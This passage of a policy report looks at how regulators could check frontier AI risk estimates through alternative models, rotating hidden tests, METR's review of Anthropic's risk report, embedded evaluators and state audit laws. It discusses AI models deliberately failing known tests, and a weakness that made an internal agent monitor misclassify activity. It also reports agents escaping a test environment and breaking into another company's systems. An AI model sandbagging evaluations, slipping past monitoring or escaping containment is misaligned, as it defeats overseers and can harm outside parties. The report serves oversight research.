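Both approaches need expert judgements and test scores, and both leave out any scenario that nobody thought of. Workshop participants suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk for this reason. Switching from a chain to a network changes the structure of the estimate but may leave most of the error in place. An alternative model based on different evidence, such as records of real attacks instead of laboratory scores, would probably add more than a change of structure.

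### Which figure should count

The regulator needs a rule for when the two models disagree. It could use the higher figure, as the output floor does for banks. Suppose σ is again one order of magnitude and nobody games the models. If an AI system's true risk is ten times the threshold, a single model misses it 15.9% of the time. With two models, the system passes only if both understate its risk at least tenfold, which happens 2.5% of the time if their errors are independent and about 6% if the error correlation ρ is 0.5.

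The drawback is more false alarms. If a system's true risk is a tenth of the threshold, a single model wrongly puts it over the threshold 15.9% of the time, but at least one of two independent models does so 29% of the time. The table compares this rule with two others. A "miss" means that a system with ten times the permitted risk passes, and a "false alarm" means that a system with a tenth of the permitted risk fails.

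| Rule | Misses, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | Misses, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Higher of two | 2.5% | 29% | 6% | 25% |
| Average of two (on the logarithmic scale) | 8% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Review if only one model is over the threshold, with reviewers right 90% of the time | 5% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

If developers are honest, averaging is better than it looks in the table. A regulator who averaged two independent estimates and made the threshold 2.4 times stricter would also miss only 2.5% of the dangerous systems, with 19% false alarms instead of 29%.

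The case for using the higher figure is that it is harder to game. Suppose a developer may choose its own alternative model and picks the one with the lowest estimate from five with independent errors. As calculated earlier, that estimate is on average 1.16σ too low. Averaging it with the shared method's figure makes the official estimate about four times too low. Under the higher-of-two rule, a low alternative can't pull the official figure below the shared one, so at worst the work spent on the alternative is wasted.

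However, that outcome is quite likely. A developer that gains nothing from an independent alternative will prefer a near-copy of the shared method, and the miss rate will then return to almost 15.9%. To prevent this, an outside evaluator could choose the alternative from an approved list, or at least be able to reject one that relies on the same data.

If the two models' errors are independent, the models fall on opposite sides of the threshold in 27% of these cases. Sending those disagreements to reviewers then works better than simple averaging only if the reviewers are right more than 80% of the time. When both models make the same mistake, they agree, so the case is not sent to reviewers. A regulator could partly make up for this by also sending reviewers a random sample of the cases in which the models agree.

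### Rotating the tests

Alternative risk models offer little protection if the developer has trained its AI model to fail the tests that supply their inputs. Keeping the tests hidden would help, but this is difficult. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models through an online interface. The developer runs that interface, so it can usually record the questions. Evaluators could work on the developer's premises instead, but the paper suggests that developers protect their secrets by issuing the evaluators' devices and monitoring what they do, which would also show the developer the tests. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the records until evaluators retire the tests.

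The number of test sets needed depends on how often they leak. If five developers each release an AI model every two months, evaluators must run 30 assessments a year. Retiring a set after every assessment would take 30 sets a year. Using the same set for all the developers in each two-month period would take only six and make their results comparable, but developers tested late might learn about the tests from those tested early.

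Changing the tests can also reveal gaming. Suppose an AI model released before the old tests existed completes 40% of both the old practice break-ins and the new ones, so the two sets are about equally hard. A developer's latest AI model completes 20% of the old set and 45% of the new one. The most likely explanation is that the latest model has learned to fail the old set. With 100 tasks in each set, a gap of 25 points is almost four times its standard error. With ten tasks in each, the same gap could easily be chance. Realistic attacks on whole networks take a long time to design and run, so evaluators may have only a few.

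Running older AI models on the new test set also helps preserve the trend. If several of them score ten points lower on the new set, analysts can adjust for the difference, much as the EU converted car emissions from the old test to the new one. Each adjustment adds more uncertainty. A regulator might change the tests often but rarely change the formulas, because a new formula changes what the risk figure means.

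Workshop participants did not agree on how often to revise a risk model, but they generally wanted new evidence to trigger revisions, not just a fixed schedule. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, or a result that contradicts one of the risk model's assumptions. A fixed schedule can be too slow when AI is advancing quickly, and wasteful when little has changed. But somebody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and developers have a reason to dispute any revision that would raise their figures. Setting a maximum age for each test would limit delays, which lasted years in the case of the EU's old emissions test.

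Alternative models, rotation and adversarial review all need experts who can write and run the tests. Workshop participants described both AI risk modelling and AI evaluation as under-resourced. The people who can design a new test are often the ones a regulator would want as reviewers.

### A published challenge to one company's estimate

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report assessed, among other risks, the risk that its AI models could lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development. It called this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and concluded that the evidence was inadequate to establish the claim.

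Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other kinds of research. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, the risk from automated research in any field was low for now. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen it, so even if every respondent had done so, the result would only have weakly supported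 the words "very low".

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR warned that people may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in such a conversation, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it read. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted this person as a no. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

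The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title and introduction told employees that the company would use it to rule a high level of capability in or out, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities that Anthropic didn't expect to see soon.

METR's most important objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had considered only full automation, but AI systems could also lead to harm by greatly speeding up research without it, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

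METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR judged the reasoning and the conclusion separately, which is useful because a bare statement of agreement would have hidden these problems.

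Despite this criticism, the risk estimate stayed at "very low", though METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. The review ran from 6 March to 27 April, when Opus 4.6 was already in public use, and it did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it asked for no redactions. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. As long as companies can block reviews, the published ones may be milder than the blocked ones.

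Anthropic did later raise its February estimate, but for a different reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. The original report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this gap had increased real-world risk, but said it was now more likely that other unknown problems of the same kind existed. METR had reviewed only the section on automated research, so the platforms were outside its task. An alternative model with the same list of scenarios would also have missed them.

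### Reviewers inside the company

People who can see how a company works are more likely to find such gaps. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early examples. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. One could make the system misclassify internal activity, which would then be much less likely to be monitored. METR said this fault would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Any risk model that assumed the monitoring worked as described would have been wrong in the same way, whatever its formula.

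The other assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the AI model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to review themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

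The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Serious problems would go to the company's board, and to the government if nobody resolved them. These terms would give reviewers more power than the Swiss nuclear regulator's reviewers had when project managers set aside their warnings.

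Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a company withdraw before evaluators publish their findings, as a way to reduce developers' legal and reputational worries. These clauses would weaken the scheme, because a company could host several assessments and disclose only the favourable results, as some developers did with scores on Chatbot Arena. Developers do have reason to worry. While assessments are voluntary, a company that accepts one takes on risks that its rivals avoid. A legal requirement for all large developers would remove that disadvantage without letting any of them withdraw.

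### Conflicts of interest and shared assumptions

Workshop participants thought that no organization should provide services to a developer and later audit that developer. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a research priority. A public body could draw an evaluator from an accredited pool for each assessment and pay it from a levy on all developers. A company could not then hire the evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

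A random draw achieves less when the pool is small. If four organizations are qualified and two have a conflict of interest with the developer, the draw is between the other two. Developers might also demand a say in who is assigned to them, as states do in international nuclear inspections. Each state must consent to the individual inspectors assigned to it, partly to protect industrial secrets.

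Much of this work is concentrated in one organization, METR. Besides the review of Anthropic's February report and the two embedded assessments, METR independently reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and a later report on the same danger, the latter in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026). For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), it assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Using one evaluator makes the companies easier to compare, but if METR overlooks something, it may do so at all four. METR also supported Anthropic's conclusion partly with its own test results, so a fault in those tests would have carried over into its review.

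People also move between evaluators, government and developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement its frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers. By publication, one had joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California agency that receives developers' risk summaries. Such moves spread expertise, and these three are not evidence of bias. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, and people who have worked together tend to make the same assumptions.

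A waiting period helps keep reviewers from favoring a company in the hope of being hired by it. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues propose similar periods for AI evaluators, mainly to keep secrets from reaching a developer's competitors. To protect evaluators' independence, the rule would also have to cover jobs at the developer they reviewed.

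Shared assumptions are harder to deal with, because they can affect people with no conflict of interest. Evaluators could write down their own estimate before they see the developer's, so that its figure doesn't influence them. Regulators could also replace embedded evaluators every year or two, before they come to see the company's practices as normal. But new evaluators have to learn the company's systems, and Charnock and colleagues expect familiarity with those systems to speed up investigations after an incident.

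### What the new laws require

American states have begun to regulate evaluators of AI systems, mostly without prescribing their conclusions. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems and must have suitable expertise. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

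The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to the summary published by CalMatters, registered auditors may not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not negotiate for or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit. The state can remove auditors from the registry if they break the rules. MLex (2026) expects the two laws to prepare the way for later audit requirements.

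Illinois's SB 315 already requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, as Charnock and colleagues report. A company could pass by following its published procedure, even if that procedure produces a risk estimate ten times too low. The law also requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, which could let the company choose whichever one it prefers.

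### A layered design

A regulator could combine these remedies so that each covers a weakness in another.

| Layer | What everyone must do | What stays open | Error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scenarios and reporting | Analyse the same minimum list, and publish a shared-method figure with its range and assumptions | Developers may add scenarios | Figures that nobody can compare |
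| Alternative model | Run one and publish its result | Its structure and data, if an evaluator accepts it as different enough | Mistakes in the shared formula or inputs |
| Protected tests | Take tests that outsiders hold and replace | Which tests come next | Training to fail known tasks |
| Outside challenge | Answer a randomly assigned reviewer's objections before release | What the reviewer examines | Missing scenarios, and safeguards that don't work as described |

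In the grid example, the threshold is an added 0.005 catastrophes a year. Suppose the shared method uses the 4% break-in rate, so that the AI model adds 0.004. The alternative model separates prepared operators from unprepared ones, in the same proportions as before, and gives 0.0059. The developer publishes both figures. People can use 0.004 to compare companies, because every company calculates it in the same way. The decision about safeguards is based on the higher figure, which is over the threshold, so the developer must add safeguards or wait while a reviewer examines the disagreement. The reviewer can focus on how many operators are unprepared and what evidence supports that number.

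Supporters of a single number will object that using alternative models in decisions is unfair, because two developers with the same shared figure could be treated differently, and a company that chose a thorough alternative might be penalized for it. The Federal Reserve rejected a mixture of models for banks because the results would not be comparable. A regulator could instead prescribe the same two models for everyone. The chance that both miss a tenfold danger would still be between 2.5% and 6%, compared with 15.9% for one model. But developers would have two fixed targets to game, and nobody would have much reason to invent a third model. The choice depends on whether regulators worry more about unequal treatment now or about both official models becoming outdated.

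Some workshop participants thought that more detailed risk models could give a false sense of accuracy, because small changes in poorly supported inputs can change the result greatly. The miss rates above have the same weakness, since they assume a σ that nobody has measured. Where there are no usable data, as with biological weapons, a regulator could drop the two figures and keep the common scenarios, protected tests and outside challenge.

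But verbal estimates do not avoid the problem. The main support for "very low" was a survey whose lowest answer covered everything up to 50%, even though the phrase sounded more cautious than a percentage. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting employees write any percentage, because a number would have shown how confident they were.

Risk estimates can also be useful when nobody believes their exact values. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. This result would help a developer decide what to fix first, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release still needs to know how large the risk is.
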